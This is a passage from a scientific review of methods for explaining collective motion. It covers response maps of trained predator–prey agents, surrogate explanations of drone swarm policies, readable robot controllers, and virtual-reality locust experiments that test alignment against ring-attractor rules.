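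The loss of coordination is also hard to interpret. According to the 2018 *Benchmark*, if removing an input makes a retrained model worse, that input was very likely informative to the original model. But the prey observe the relative positions of both predators and other prey, and Mi and colleagues don't say whether they masked both. Prey that can't locate predators have nothing to flee from, so their lack of coordination would not show that prey normally respond to one another.

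*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025) recommends comparing the effect of removing the highest-scoring inputs with that of removing the lowest-scoring ones. For the prey, this could mean retraining once without the nearest predator's position and once without an input that scored close to zero.

Mi and colleagues did run one test on the original policy. They fixed the prey's acceleration at its maximum while the trained policy was running, and the prey still formed compact groups, so varying the acceleration is not what brings them together. Researchers could test orientation in the same way by replacing each neighbour's heading with one from another moment. These replaced headings would again give the network unfamiliar inputs, which retraining avoids, so the evidence is most convincing when both kinds of test agree.

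The orientation result shows that prey can learn to align without seeing which way their neighbours face. This is consistent with evidence from mosquitofish and with hand-written models that produce aligned groups without an alignment rule.

### Mapping the policy across space

To connect a prey's actions to the group's behaviour, Mi and colleagues introduce the Agent Response Map (ARM). They make one as follows:

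1. Freeze the simulation at one moment.
2. Place an extra, virtual prey at some point in the arena. The other agents can't perceive it, so it doesn't change their behaviour.
3. Work out what the virtual prey would observe from there.
4. Feed that observation into the trained policy or critic and record the output.
5. Repeat for points across the whole arena and colour each one according to the output.

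The result resembles the response maps for fish. Those maps average the responses that happened to occur, so the places fish usually occupy can be mistaken for reactions to their neighbours. An ARM avoids this problem because the researcher chooses the position and gets the network's response directly.

Mi and colleagues kept the predators still for the first 100 time units, let them hunt, then stopped them again at 150. They mapped the prey's turning rate at several moments and found that it changed abruptly across the predators' Voronoi boundary. A Voronoi diagram divides space into one region per predator, each containing the points closer to that predator than to any other. With two predators on an open plane, the boundary is the line halfway between them. Near the boundary, the turning rate changed by about 40 per unit of distance, compared with less than 5 elsewhere.

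The prey also gathered on this boundary, at an average distance of about 0.05 from it. When the predators moved, the boundary moved and the prey followed it. The prey strayed farther when the predators were twice as fast as they were, but they generally returned within 30 seconds of the predators stopping. Mi and colleagues conclude that prey implicitly learn the geometry of their surroundings and use the boundary as a target.

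### How much follows from fleeing

Mi and colleagues attribute the jump to fleeing, because prey on opposite sides of the boundary must turn in different directions to escape a predator. They don't consider that fleeing could also explain why the prey gather at the boundary, even if they aren't aiming for it. If each prey flees the nearest predator, both the jump in the map and the gathering follow from geometry.

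Suppose one predator is at −1 and another at +1 on an east–west line, so the boundary runs north–south through 0. A prey at −0.01, facing north, has its nearest predator to the west and turns right. At +0.01, its nearest predator is to the east and it turns left. If the maximum turning rate is 0.5 radians per second in either direction, as in Li and colleagues' simulation, the turning rate changes by 1 radian per second over a distance of 0.02, which is a gradient of 50. Measured over half that distance, the gradient would be 100, so a value such as 40 depends partly on how closely spaced the points on the map are.

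Fleeing also brings the prey to the boundary and keeps them there, because prey on either side move towards it and those that cross it turn back. On the boundary, the two predators are equally close, so their pushes to the east and west cancel. Prey to the north of the predators continue north, close together and with the same heading, even if they ignore one another. They would then seem to be interacting when they are only responding to the same predators.

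The order of the inputs itself creates a jump in the network's output. The observation lists predators from nearest to farthest, so two of them swap places at the boundary. Almost any network that treats the first place differently from the second will change its output abruptly there, even before training. Mapping an untrained network would show how much of the jump comes from the ordering. But an untrained network would turn prey towards the boundary from both sides only by chance, so that part of the result does depend on training.

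The map shows how the policy responds throughout the arena, including places that prey seldom visit, and researchers can make it without first proposing a rule. It would be more informative if they subtracted the map that a simple fleeing rule would produce and examined what was left.

Another test could distinguish fleeing from aiming for the boundary. A prey needs the positions of at least two predators to locate the boundary, but it can flee using the position of just one. Hiding the second-nearest predator should therefore disrupt prey that aim for the boundary but make little difference to prey that only flee the nearest. Even if the prey did aim for the boundary, researchers would have to look inside the network to find out how it represents the boundary, as they do when they search for circuits.

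### Choosing a fair comparison

Mi and colleagues compared their trained prey with agents following the three hand-written models of Reynolds, Vicsek and Couzin. Those agents settled about 0.10 from the Voronoi boundary, twice as far as the trained prey. After a sudden push, the trained prey stayed within 0.15 of the boundary and quickly returned, while the agents in all three models strayed farther. Mi and colleagues take these results as evidence that the boundary is the prey's target and that their method outperforms typical swarm models.

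None of the three models originally included predators, and Mi and colleagues don't describe how, or whether, they made the agents respond to predators. If the agents ignored the predators, they had no reason to stay near the boundary, and 0.10 may just be where they happened to be. A better comparison would be agents that follow a hand-written rule for fleeing the nearest predator, with the same speed and turning limits as the trained prey. If those agents also settled at 0.05, the result would need no further explanation.

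A study of simulated ants has a better-matched control. In *Ant swarm functional control via stigmergic Reinforcement Learning agents*, Pitteri, Guizzo and colleagues (2026) added 30 trained agents to a colony of 300 ants that follow trails of pheromone, a chemical the ants leave behind. The trained agents released more pheromone than the ants, which could itself have explained any improvement. The researchers therefore ran a comparison in which they instead added 30 ants that released the same larger amount but moved like ordinary ants. On a score for trail formation where values closer to zero are better, the original colony averaged −5.99, the colony with these extra ants −3.63, and the colony with trained agents −1.43. Extra pheromone therefore accounted for about half of the improvement, and the learned movements for the rest.

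An ARM may also place virtual prey in situations that real prey rarely encountered in training. Prey in Li and colleagues' simulation started each episode in random positions, so they had some experience of most places, but they may rarely have been alone and far from a flock that had already settled on the boundary. Mi and colleagues don't state the virtual prey's heading, which matters because the same predator can require a left or right turn depending on which way the prey is facing. Real prey returned after the sudden push, which is some reassurance, but the push moved them less than 0.15 from the boundary. Releasing real prey at random points and comparing their first turns with the map would test the map more fully.

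### Shapes and walls

Mi and colleagues also applied the method to simulated robots that fill a target shape, either a star or the letter B. This time they mapped the critic's estimates of how much reward a robot can expect. At first the estimates were highest in the empty centre of the shape. As robots filled the centre, the highest estimates moved towards the shape's edge. The results for the letter B were similar even with random noise added to the robots' observations.

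This is a useful check that an ARM can recover a pattern researchers expect, but it explains less about emergence than the predator–prey case. A robot receives a reward only if it is inside the shape, avoids collisions and keeps exploring empty areas. It can also sense unoccupied parts of the shape nearby, so a well-trained critic should give high values to empty places inside the shape. The robots act on the policy, so a map of the critic shows which places training made valuable, but not necessarily where the robots will go.

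To separate the prey's response to walls from their response to predators in the walled arena, Mi and colleagues replaced the relative position of the nearest predator with zero at all times, so that it gave no direction to flee in. The prey swirled steadily without hitting the walls. The critic's values fell towards the walls and were higher at the prey's actual positions than at the nearest points on the wall. Mi and colleagues conclude that swirling is a way of avoiding walls.

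They describe the prey as perceiving a predator at their own position, but the zeros could equally mean there is no predator, as in Li and colleagues' test. The prey might behave differently if the network's input distinguished the two cases. The low values near the walls are expected, because prey lose points for touching a wall. These values help explain why prey stay away from walls, but not why the prey circle instead of stopping or turning back.

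### Explaining a stand-in for the policy

Researchers sometimes explain a complicated network by training a simpler model, called a surrogate, to imitate part of it. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) did this with a drone swarm in *Probabilistic Energy Modeling Unifies Versatile Swarm Control*. The training reward explicitly encourages drones to stay together, match velocities and avoid collisions, which explains why they flock. The researchers wanted to know how much weight each drone gives to each of its six nearest neighbours. As in the zebrafish study, the network calculates an attention weight for each neighbour.

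The surrogate predicts these weights from quantities such as a neighbour's distance, its rank from nearest to farthest, and how soon the two drones would collide. On data it had not seen, it explained 62 per cent of the variance in the weights. Zhou and colleagues then applied SHAP to the surrogate and found that distance and rank contributed most to its predictions. A drone also gave more weight to neighbours that were turning towards it or about to collide with it, and to neighbours at risk of hitting an obstacle, even when it was in no danger itself. In sparse groups, the three nearest neighbours received the most weight, while near the intended density all six received about the same.

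Zhou and colleagues state that the SHAP scores describe the surrogate and not the policy, that the limit of six neighbours comes from the design, and that the results show associations but do not establish any causal effect on performance. The remaining 38 per cent of the variance could include important exceptions.

Attention weights also don't fully show how a drone responds to its neighbours. The policy receives the neighbours' states directly as well as through the attention mechanism, so a drone could react strongly to a neighbour with a low weight. Zhou and colleagues call for targeted interventions to find out which patterns of attention matter. One would be to give all six neighbours equal weight in simulated flight and see whether the drones collide more often.

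### Controllers built to be readable

Some designers avoid needing a surrogate by using controllers that people can read. A finite-state machine consists of a few behaviours and the conditions for switching between them. *Physics-Informed Modeling and Control of Emergent Behaviors in Robot Swarms* (2026) describes a hand-written one for foraging robots. Each robot avoids any nearby wall first, then any nearby robot, and otherwise takes any resource it is carrying to the nest. A behaviour tree arranges conditions and actions in branches. At each control step, the program works through the branches in order, and each branch returns "success", "failure" or "running".

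A computer can also assemble such controllers. *Automatic modular design of robot swarms using behavior trees* (Ligot, Kuckling and colleagues, 2020) compares two methods from the AutoMoDe family, which searches for good combinations of ready-made modules. The modules are six behaviours, such as exploring or moving towards a light, and six conditions, such as being on a black floor. Chocolate combines them into finite-state machines, and Maple combines them into behaviour trees. The paper also compares both methods with EvoStick, which evolves a neural network. That network has only 50 adjustable weights, but reading them doesn't show what a robot will do.

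When Ligot and colleagues tested the controllers in simulation, EvoStick was significantly better than the two readable methods at gathering 20 robots in one place, and all three were about equally good at foraging. On real robots, EvoStick was significantly worse than both readable methods at both tasks. Hasselmann, Ligot and colleagues found a similar reversal across five tasks in *Empirical assessment and comparison of neuro-evolutionary methods for the automatic off-line design* (2021). Several kinds of evolved network performed well in simulation, but on real robots they were only slightly better than moving at random and significantly worse than Chocolate. The drop in performance from simulation to real robots also depends on the hardware. In *Automatic off-line design of robot swarms* (2023), EvoStick transferred better to a second type of robot.

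These results don't show that readable controllers are always as good as learned ones. In Zhou and colleagues' simulations with 10 to 100 drones, the trained policy succeeded in 96 to 100 per cent of runs, while one rule-based controller succeeded in less than 10 per cent among dense obstacles. Zhou and colleagues didn't test AutoMoDe, and their tasks were different.

The form of a readable controller can also limit what it does. When both methods had 200,000 simulation runs to search for a design, Chocolate was better than Maple at foraging because its robots learned to leave the nest immediately and search only where food could be. Maple's trees could not express this strategy, because they allow only one condition to end each behaviour. With just 5,000 runs, Maple did better than Chocolate, since it had fewer designs to search. Ligot and colleagues could identify the missing strategy because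 they could read both kinds of controller.

Other designs train only part of the controller. In *Ant-inspired Walling Strategies for Scalable Swarm Separation* (2025), a trained network decides when to switch between the states of a finite-state machine. The learned controller in *Physics-Informed Modeling* sets only physical quantities, such as how strongly robots spread out at random. People can read the possible behaviours in such systems, but may not know why the network produced one at a particular moment.

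A large language model can write a readable controller from a spoken or written instruction. *CommandSwarm* (2026) uses behaviour trees as the controllers because a program can check each tree and reject it if it contains forbidden actions.

Researchers can also extract a readable rule after training. *MAVIPER* (Milani, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) turns policies trained by multi-agent reinforcement learning into decision trees, which choose an action through a series of simple tests. The tree is the agents' actual local rule if they then use it, but if they keep using the network, the tree is a surrogate and may differ from it. *Understandable Controller Extraction from Video Observations of Swarms* (2022) instead inferred behaviour trees from a swarm's movements, and recovered 75 out of 100 exactly. The test swarms were all simulated and did follow behaviour trees, so this doesn't show how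 well the method would describe a neural network.

Even a readable controller explains only what each robot does. In Ligot and colleagues' gathering task, the floor has two black areas, and the score is the share of robots on the fuller one. The simplest controller they tested makes a robot explore until it reaches a black area and then stop. This rule is easy to understand, but it doesn't show how the robots will divide between the areas. If each of the 20 robots stopped on one area or the other with equal probability, the fuller area would hold 59 per cent of them on average. The best median score that Chocolate or Maple achieved in simulation was 65 per cent, only slightly better than robots would do with no way to agree on an area.

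## Testing between rules that produce the same pattern

A rule that reproduces a pattern is only a candidate explanation, because other rules may fit the same observations equally well. Researchers call this problem non-identifiability. For example, a whole group can move in one direction even when no member responds to another's heading. This possibility is easy to overlook because the more obvious explanation is that members match one another's headings, as Vicsek's agents do.

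### Alignment from attraction

Lizárraga and de Aguiar (2025), in *Swarming and Flocking Unified Through Aggregation*, describe one way this can happen. Each agent has its own preferred velocity, $\mathbf f_i$, which it would keep if it were alone. It is also drawn towards the centre of the group, $\bar{\mathbf x}$, and the pull grows with distance:

$$\frac{d\mathbf x_i}{dt}=\mathbf f_i+\alpha\,(\bar{\mathbf x}-\mathbf x_i),$$

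where $\alpha$ is the strength of the pull. No other agent's heading appears in the equation.

Suppose two agents start at the same point and $\alpha$ is 0.5. Per unit of time, one prefers to move one unit east and one unit north, and the other prefers one unit east and one unit south. They come into line as follows:

1. At the start both agents are at the centre, so there is no pull and their headings differ by 90 degrees.
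2. As they move apart, the pull on each one grows. After two units of time, the northern agent is 1.26 units north of the centre. The pull of 0.5 × 1.26 = 0.63 towards the south leaves it moving north at only 0.37.
3. As its distance from the centre approaches 2 units, the pull approaches 1 and cancels its northward preference. The southern agent is in the mirror-image position, so both end up travelling due east.

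In a larger group, each agent likewise settles where the pull makes up the difference between its preferred velocity and the group's average, so all the agents then move at that average velocity.

The common direction in this model is the average of the agents' preferences. If those preferences cancel out, the group stops, whereas Vicsek's agents can settle on a direction that none of them preferred beforehand. Researchers who knew how each animal moves when alone could use this difference to test between the two models.

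The agents' spacing would be less helpful. Lizárraga and de Aguiar also simulated agents whose response to the pull varied at random. In one set of runs, polarisation fell below 0.4 at a noise setting of about 20, but the agents stayed evenly spread out until about 40. Between those settings, the agents were no longer aligned but were spaced much as they had been when aligned.

### Turning away from a predator

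Collective escape was another behaviour that seemed to require alignment. In a 2015 experiment by Herbert-Read and colleagues, a school of Pacific blue-eyes swam round a ring-shaped tank until a piston shot out in front of them. A few of the nearest fish turned and swam away quickly, and in most trials the rest of the school followed. *An Alignment-Free Explanation for Collective Predator Evasion in Moving Animal Groups* (Strömbom and Futterman, 2025) simulated this with 51 agents. Agents were attracted to and repelled by their neighbours in both versions of the model, and in one they also matched their neighbours' average heading. Only agents close to the predator could detect it.

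The table shows how often the group turned round successfully, based on 7,000 runs for each entry.

| Speed of agents that detected the predator, relative to the others | Attraction and repulsion | With alignment added |
|---|---|---|
| Same | 65% | 97% |
| Twice as fast | 87% | 97% |
| Three times | 95% | 99% |
| Four times | 97% | 99% |

If startled fish swim much faster than the others, a successful escape is almost no evidence of whether the school uses alignment. How the turn unfolds is better evidence. In both versions, the groups began to turn at a similar rate, but without alignment the turn slowed once slightly more than half of the movement was away from the predator. Strömbom and Futterman suggest repeating the piston experiment with golden shiners and mosquitofish, which don't seem to use alignment, and with barred flagtails, which do. They expect only the flagtails to turn without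 slowing midway.

The species being compared may differ in size and speed as well as in their rules. The slowdown in the simulated averages comes partly from groups that split up or never finished turning, so comparing only successful turns would show whether the slowdown is part of the manoeuvre.

The proposal still illustrates a general procedure for choosing between rules:

1. List the rival rules that reproduce the pattern.
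2. Find a condition in which they predict different behaviour.
3. Create that condition.
4. Score each rule by how well it predicted the result.

The most thorough use of this procedure so far concerns marching locusts.

### Locusts in a ring

Young desert locusts march in bands before they can fly. In *From disorder to order in marching locusts*, Buhl, Sumpter and colleagues (2006) put different numbers of them in a ring-shaped arena. When there were only a few, they moved in both directions. At intermediate densities, they marched the same way for long periods and then suddenly reversed. At high densities, they kept to one direction throughout. Buhl and colleagues found a critical density at which marching began, and concluded that this confirmed the rapid change from disorder to order predicted by physicists' models. In the Vicsek model, this change happens because agents with more neighbours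 can average out more of the errors in their headings.

Other rules reproduced the same behaviour. Dyson and colleagues mention a model by Yates and colleagues that modified the usual alignment rule, and one by Bode and colleagues that combined alignment with attraction. In Dyson and colleagues' own model, locusts reverse after meeting one or two others, and the animals' positions aren't included. Other researchers have proposed that locusts chase those ahead and flee those behind, because locusts sometimes eat one another.

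Ried, Müller and Briegel (2017), in *Modelling collective motion based on the principle of agency*, simulated agents that learn their own rule. Each agent perceives only whether more of its neighbours are moving in its direction or the opposite one. With one fixed rule based on this perception, groups of 10, 40 and 70 agents showed the same three types of behaviour as the locusts. Agents could also learn a suitable rule, but they were rewarded for moving with the majority, so it isn't surprising that they learned to align. Ried and colleagues point out that researchers generally test such rules by the group behaviour they produce, rather than directly against the behaviour of individual animals.

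The ring makes the rules hard to tell apart. A locust in it can go only clockwise or anticlockwise, so it marches the same way as the others whether it matches its neighbours' direction or chases the locust in front.

### Removing smell and sight

*The behavioral mechanisms governing collective motion in swarming locusts* (Sayin, Couzin-Fuchs and colleagues, 2025) reports tests that distinguish between these rules. The researchers first investigated which senses locusts use. During an outbreak in Kenya in 2020, they took locusts from marching bands, altered one of their senses, marked them with paint and put them back.

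Researchers clipped the antennae of 89 locusts so that they couldn't smell, painted over the parts of the eyes that detect polarised light in 54, and completely blinded 114. Another 110 were handled in the same way but kept all their senses. The blinded locusts moved in random directions, while the other three groups marched with the band. In dense bands, the blinded locusts often bumped into others, but in many cases contact alone didn't guide them. This counts against models in which collisions line the locusts up.

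Sayin and colleagues conclude that vision is necessary and sufficient for coordination. The field test supports only the claim that it is necessary, because locusts that couldn't smell could still feel their neighbours. Better evidence that vision is sufficient comes from virtual reality, where a locust can see its neighbours but can't touch or smell them.

### Separating density from order

In a real group, density and order tend to rise together, so a locust in a crowded band usually has better-aligned neighbours than one in a sparse band. To separate density from order, Sayin and colleagues placed a single locust in an arena that projected a three-dimensional virtual band all around it. The locust could walk freely, and the system compensated for its movement so that it never reached an edge.

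The virtual bands had densities of 1 to 64 locusts per square metre, a slightly wider range than in the ring experiment. Their order varied from 0 (random headings) to 1 (identical headings). The researchers tested 64 combinations of density and order in 421 trials.

An agent that averages the headings of all neighbours within a fixed distance should align better with the band as density rises, at least when the band is only partly ordered. If the order is 0.5, an agent that copies one randomly chosen neighbour will have an average alignment with the band of 0.5, where 1 is perfect. An agent that averages the headings of 16 neighbours will score more than 0.9, because most of their deviations cancel out.

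The real locusts' alignment rose strongly with the order of the virtual band, but the band's density had no significant effect. The locusts walked similar total distances in all conditions, so the band's order affected where they went more than how far they walked. Each combination of order and density had only six or seven trials on average, so the overall trend is more reliable than any single comparison.

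The lack of a density effect counts against the rule that a locust averages the headings of all neighbours within a fixed distance. It doesn't rule out alignment, because a locust that matched the headings of a fixed number of nearest neighbours would also be unaffected by density. A locust that chased its neighbours would follow an ordered band too. Telling alignment from chasing requires conditions in which the two would take the locust to different places.

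### Neighbours as bumps of neural activity

Sayin and colleagues propose that a locust keeps track of its neighbours' bearings, meaning the directions in which they lie, but not which way they are heading. Their model of how it chooses where to go is called a ring attractor. It is a network of neurons arranged in a ring, each representing one direction, and it works as follows:

1. Each visible neighbour excites the neurons for its bearing, creating a bump of activity.
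2. Neurons for similar directions excite one another, while neurons for very different directions inhibit one another.
3. Bumps that are close together merge. Bumps that are far apart compete until one suppresses the other.
4. The locust moves in the direction of the remaining bump.

For example, suppose each bump is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 30 degrees. If one neighbour is 20 degrees to the left and another is 20 degrees to the right, the combined curve has one peak, straight ahead. If they are each 50 degrees to the side, the curve has two peaks and only one survives. In the full model, the angle at which one peak splits into two also depends on how strongly the neurons excite and inhibit one another.

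### Tests in which the rules disagree

Another explanation for marching is the optomotor response, a reflex that makes many animals move with a large moving pattern around them. Sayin and colleagues tested this by comparing gregarious locusts, which are reared together and are attracted to others, with solitarious locusts of the same species, which are reared alone and avoid others. If the reflex caused marching, we might expect it to be stronger in gregarious locusts.

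Both gregarious and solitarious locusts turned with a field of moving dots, and solitarious locusts responded slightly more. But when surrounded by a perfectly ordered virtual band, only gregarious locusts marched with it. The reflex to turn with visual motion is therefore not enough to produce marching. It could still contribute to marching in gregarious locusts, if solitarious locusts have the same reflex but their avoidance of others overrides it.

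The researchers also placed locusts just behind a virtual band that was moving away. The locusts followed it and covered about as much ground as those surrounded by a band. Locusts in a full virtual band, and in a real arena with 2,000 others, also tended to follow closely behind a neighbour. These results fit pursuit, but a locust that matched the direction of the band in front would have followed it too.

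Two further experiments put the rules in conflict. In one, a locust saw two virtual locusts ahead, marching side by side, and the researchers varied the gap between them. In the other, a locust stood midway between two virtual bands marching in the same direction, each 8 or 50 centimetres away. Each locust in these bands lasted only a tenth of a second, so the real one couldn't pick one out and follow it.

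| Condition | Prediction if locusts match the direction of motion | Prediction of the ring attractor | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two virtual locusts close together | March in the same direction | Follow midway between them | Midway |
| Two virtual locusts farther apart | March in the same direction | Follow one of them | Followed one |
| Midway between two bands | March in the same direction as the bands | Walk towards one band | Walked towards one band |

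In the test with two bands, the model with alignment and attraction makes the same prediction as the optomotor response. The two bands attract the locust equally in opposite directions, so the attractions cancel and only alignment is left.

### Scoring the predictions

Fifty locusts took part in the test with two bands, and not all of them walked in exactly the predicted direction. Sayin and colleagues therefore estimated the most common directions and calculated how likely these were under each hypothesis, including the hypothesis that locusts walk at random.

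A made-up example shows why it helps to include random walking in the comparison. Suppose ten locusts stand between two bands. Four go left, four go right, one goes forwards with the bands and one goes back. Alignment gives forwards a probability of 0.7 and each other direction 0.1. The ring attractor gives left and right 0.4 each, and forwards and back 0.1 each. Random walking gives every direction 0.25. The results are about 9,400 times as likely under the ring attractor as under alignment, but only seven times as likely as under random walking. Ten locusts would therefore provide overwhelming evidence against alignment but only fairly modest evidence for the ring attractor.

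The test also has to include the right rival rules. A simpler rule can also produce the locusts' change from walking midway between two targets to choosing one, which is the response that seems to support the ring attractor most directly. Suppose the two targets are always 10 centimetres ahead of a locust, and each pulls it with a strength of one divided by the distance. If the targets are 5 centimetres to the left and right and the locust strays 1 centimetre to the right, the sideways pulls are 0.034 to the right and 0.044 to the left, so it returns to the middle. If they are 20 centimetres to the left and right, the same error gives pulls of 0.041 to the right and 0.039 to the left, so the locust drifts towards the target on the right without any competition between neurons.

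These two rules make slightly different predictions about where the locust ends up. With the wider gap, the locust following the simpler rule would settle 2.7 centimetres inside the line of the target it follows, because the other target still pulls on it. If a ring attractor had completely suppressed the other target, the locust would walk directly behind the chosen one. Detecting that difference would take accurate tracking and many trials.

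The locusts chose one band, which shows that alignment didn't dominate their response at those distances. They may still follow an alignment rule that works only at closer range, or one too weak to matter when a locust is slightly closer to one band and therefore more attracted to it.

In the Max Planck Society's *Rewriting the rules of locust swarms* (2025), Sayin says that the ring attractor can account for all of the team's key findings, but only some of them support it over rival rules. The tests with two targets and two bands support a rule based on neighbours' positions, in which neighbours compete for the locust's attention. The effect of order and the pursuit of receding bands fit the model, but they also fit other rules. The model is biologically plausible because fruit flies and other animals have ring-shaped networks that represent directions, but nobody has yet described the circuit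 that locusts use to follow one another.

### Looking again at the 2006 recordings

The virtual reality results seemed to contradict the ring experiment, so Sayin and colleagues reanalysed its recordings, allowing for finite-size effects, and found that order did not depend on density there either. Couzin, who worked on both studies, said, "Things we thought we saw weren't there" (quoted in Wright, *Desert Locusts Follow Unexpected Motion Rules*).

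In the ring, such effects could make small groups seem to reverse more often. Suppose each locust moves in the group's direction 80 per cent of the time, whatever the group's size. In a group of five, the majority moves the other way about 6 per cent of the time by chance, so the recording shows repeated reversals. In a group of 35, this almost never happens, although its members are no better aligned.

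The rates that Dyson and colleagues fitted to the same recordings suggest a different conclusion. In their equation, a majority tends to sustain itself only if the rate of turning after meeting two others, $r_3$, is more than four times the rate of spontaneous turning, $r_1$. When they fitted each group size separately, $r_3$ was below this threshold at the four smallest sizes and well above it at the three largest. Their method is least reliable for small groups, because each turn changes the group's average a lot. Still, someone needs to explain why the two analyses disagree before treating the effect of density as a statistical artefact.

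Some physicists also question how much the new experiments count against the Vicsek model. Alexandre Solon of Sorbonne University told Wright that nobody would expect the model to accurately describe a single locust facing such complex stimuli, because it uses simplified assumptions to capture universal properties of groups. Suraj Shankar of the University of Michigan agreed that it describes generic phenomena, but welcomed the experiments as a guide to revising simple models.

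Their defence is reasonable if the Vicsek model is meant only to show how a group could become ordered, but it does not support the claim that locusts follow Vicsek's rule. If the reanalysis holds up, it also weakens the case for applying the model to whole groups of locusts, because the rapid change with density was the group-level prediction that Buhl and colleagues believed they had confirmed.

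### From one locust to a marching band

A rule that predicts how one locust behaves among virtual neighbours must also produce marching when every locust follows it. Sayin and colleagues report that a group of simulated agents with ring attractors can become highly ordered. *Allocentric flocking* (Salahshour and Couzin, 2025) shows that this order depends on how the ring represents directions.

A ring can be egocentric, with bearings relative to the animal's body, such as "to my right", or allocentric, with bearings relative to the outside world, such as "to the east". If activity settles at one point on an egocentric ring, the animal keeps turning by the same amount and walks in a circle, unless that point corresponds to straight ahead. On an allocentric ring, the same activity keeps the animal going in one direction.

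In simulations of 80 agents, those with egocentric rings gathered in dense clusters and had similar headings to their nearest neighbours, but the clusters didn't travel and the group never moved together as a whole. With allocentric rings, the agents travelled together when their attraction to one another was neither too weak nor too strong. Rapidly switching between the two kinds of representation could improve their coordination further.

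The ring attractor therefore explains marching only if locusts represent their neighbours' bearings relative to the outside world, which the tests with two targets and two bands don't establish. The field experiment doesn't establish it either. Locusts that couldn't detect polarised light, one of the cues animals use to keep track of direction, still marched, but they could have relied on the sun or distant landmarks instead. An experimenter could also use virtual reality to shift the distant scenery while leaving the virtual neighbours in place, and see whether the locust temporarily goes off course. The shift would have to avoid triggering the optomotor response, which also makes locusts turn with moving scenery.

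### When pursuit looks like alignment

Researchers who can't control an animal's neighbours may find it hard to tell whether it aligns with them. *Bearing, heading and the perceptual geometry of collective motion* (Salahshour, 2026) shows that an animal can appear to align with its neighbours even if it responds only to their positions. This happens when it perceives those positions with a delay. It then steers towards where each neighbour was a moment ago, so how it turns depends partly on how the neighbour has moved since.

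For a neighbour at distance $d$, the apparent strength of alignment is

$$g(d)=-\frac{\eta\,\tau v}{2d}\,\frac{d}{dd}\bigl[d\,K(d)\bigr],$$

where $K(d)$ is the strength of attraction, $\tau$ the delay, $v$ the neighbour's speed and $\eta$ how readily the animal turns. If attraction falls off as $e^{-d/2}$, then $d\,K(d)$ is 0.61 at a distance of 1, 0.74 at 2 and 0.54 at 4. It rises up to 2 and falls after that, so the animal appears to turn against a neighbour's heading at short range and to match it at long range. In Salahshour's simulations, the change came at a distance of 1.95, close to the predicted value.

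Tracking can cause similar errors. Many studies infer an animal's heading from how its position changes between frames, rather than recording which way its body points. Salahshour simulated agents that responded only to bearings and analysed their tracks both ways. Alignment wrongly accounted for at most 0.085 per cent of the fitted social response with true body orientation, and up to 9 per cent with heading inferred from movement.

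An analysis can also miss real alignment. Salahshour added a known alignment rule to simulations based on pigeon recordings, keeping the recorded positions, and his analysis failed to detect even the strongest version almost every time. In recordings of rummy-nose tetras, he found a small effect of neighbours' headings when he measured each fish's turning over the following tenth of a second, but not when he measured it over a period centred on the same moment. So the weak evidence for alignment in mosquitofish and golden shiners doesn't show that these fish never align.

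Salahshour recommends controlling the neighbour directly. An experimenter could rotate a virtual animal's body while keeping it in the same place relative to the real one. If the real animal responded, it might be reacting to the neighbour's apparent size rather than its orientation, because a body looks wider from the side than from behind. Changing the size of the image separately, while keeping its midpoint fixed, would help to distinguish these two responses.

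## Checking whether an explanation holds for other swarms

Experiments with virtual neighbours can show what rule a locust follows in a laboratory, but not whether the same rule explains the behaviour of a band of a million locusts, a school of fish or a swarm of robots. Whether it does depends partly on how the groups differ.

### What can change

| What changes | What the explanation has to predict | Example |
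|---|---|---|
| Group size | How order and fluctuations change with the number of agents | Schools of copying fish are less ordered when they are larger |
| Settings, such as speed or noise | Where one pattern gives way to another | Couzin's groups switch from a mill to parallel motion as the alignment zone widens |
| Surroundings | Which behaviours depend on walls, light or predators | Trained prey swirl when the arena has walls |
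| Task | Which responses stay the same when the goal changes | Drones may still favour their nearest neighbours when they switch from patrolling to racing |
| Species or hardware | Which differences in body and senses matter | A rule based on vision should fail in animals that navigate by touch |

In each case, the prediction is a strong test only if the researcher doesn't adjust the explanation to fit the new group. Measuring the settings again for every group can show that the form of the rule carries over, but not that the rule predicts anything about the next group. Jhawar and colleagues' result for *Etroplus* is fairly convincing because the estimated pull towards disorder didn't depend on group size.

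Group size is often the easiest thing to change when checking an explanation. *Giant Diffusion at Flocking Transitions* (2026) found strong finite-size effects in almost the entire ordered region of two flocking models, not just near the transition between order and disorder, where physicists usually look for them. An explanation that ignores group size may therefore fail even for a group well inside the ordered range.

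### Writing equations without knowing the rule

Physicists have found that systems with very different parts can follow the same large-scale laws, a phenomenon they call universality. Jentsch and Lee (2026), in *Hydrodynamics, Renormalization Group, and Universality Classes Far from Equilibrium*, compare it to adding up many independent random numbers. The total of a thousand dice rolls follows a bell curve, and so does the number of heads in a thousand coin tosses. The curve depends only on an average and a spread, so you can't tell from its shape whether it came from dice or coins.

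In 1995 John Toner and Yuhai Tu applied this idea to flocks. They described a flock as a kind of fluid, with a density $\rho$ and a velocity $\mathbf v$ at each place. They didn't derive its equations from a rule for individual birds. Jentsch and Lee set out the general method, which for a flock works as follows:

1. Choose the quantities that change slowly over large distances, here density and velocity.
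2. List what must be true whatever the individual rule is. Agents don't appear or vanish, for example, and no place, time or direction is special.
3. Write down every term that these conditions allow, and drop those that become negligible at large scales.
4. Add random noise to stand for everything left out.

Mahault, Ginelli and Chaté (2019), in *Quantitative Assessment of the Toner and Tu Theory of Polar Flocks*, give the resulting equations as

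$$\partial_t\rho+\nabla\cdot(\rho\mathbf v)=0,$$

$$\begin{aligned}\partial_t\mathbf v={}&(\alpha-\beta|\mathbf v|^2)\mathbf v-\nabla P+\mathbf f\\&+D_2(\mathbf v\cdot\nabla)^2\mathbf v+D_1\nabla(\nabla\cdot\mathbf v)+D_0\nabla^2\mathbf v\\&-\lambda_3\nabla|\mathbf v|^2-\lambda_2(\nabla\cdot\mathbf v)\mathbf v-\lambda_1(\mathbf v\cdot\nabla)\mathbf v .\end{aligned}$$

The first equation means that agents leaving one place must arrive in an adjacent one. In the second, the term with $\alpha$ and $\beta$ gives the flock a preferred speed of $\sqrt{\alpha/\beta}$ but no preferred direction. If $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 4, the preferred speed is 0.5, so a slower flock speeds up to 0.5 and a faster one slows down to it. The pressure $P$ pushes agents out of crowded areas, the $D$ terms smooth out differences in velocity, and $\mathbf f$ is the noise.

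The three $\lambda$ terms describe how the flock's motion carries changes in velocity along with it. An ordinary fluid obeys the same laws whether the observer is at rest or moving at constant velocity, which sets $\lambda_1$ to 1 and the other two to zero. The agents move relative to a fixed background, such as the ground, so this restriction doesn't apply and all three terms stay.

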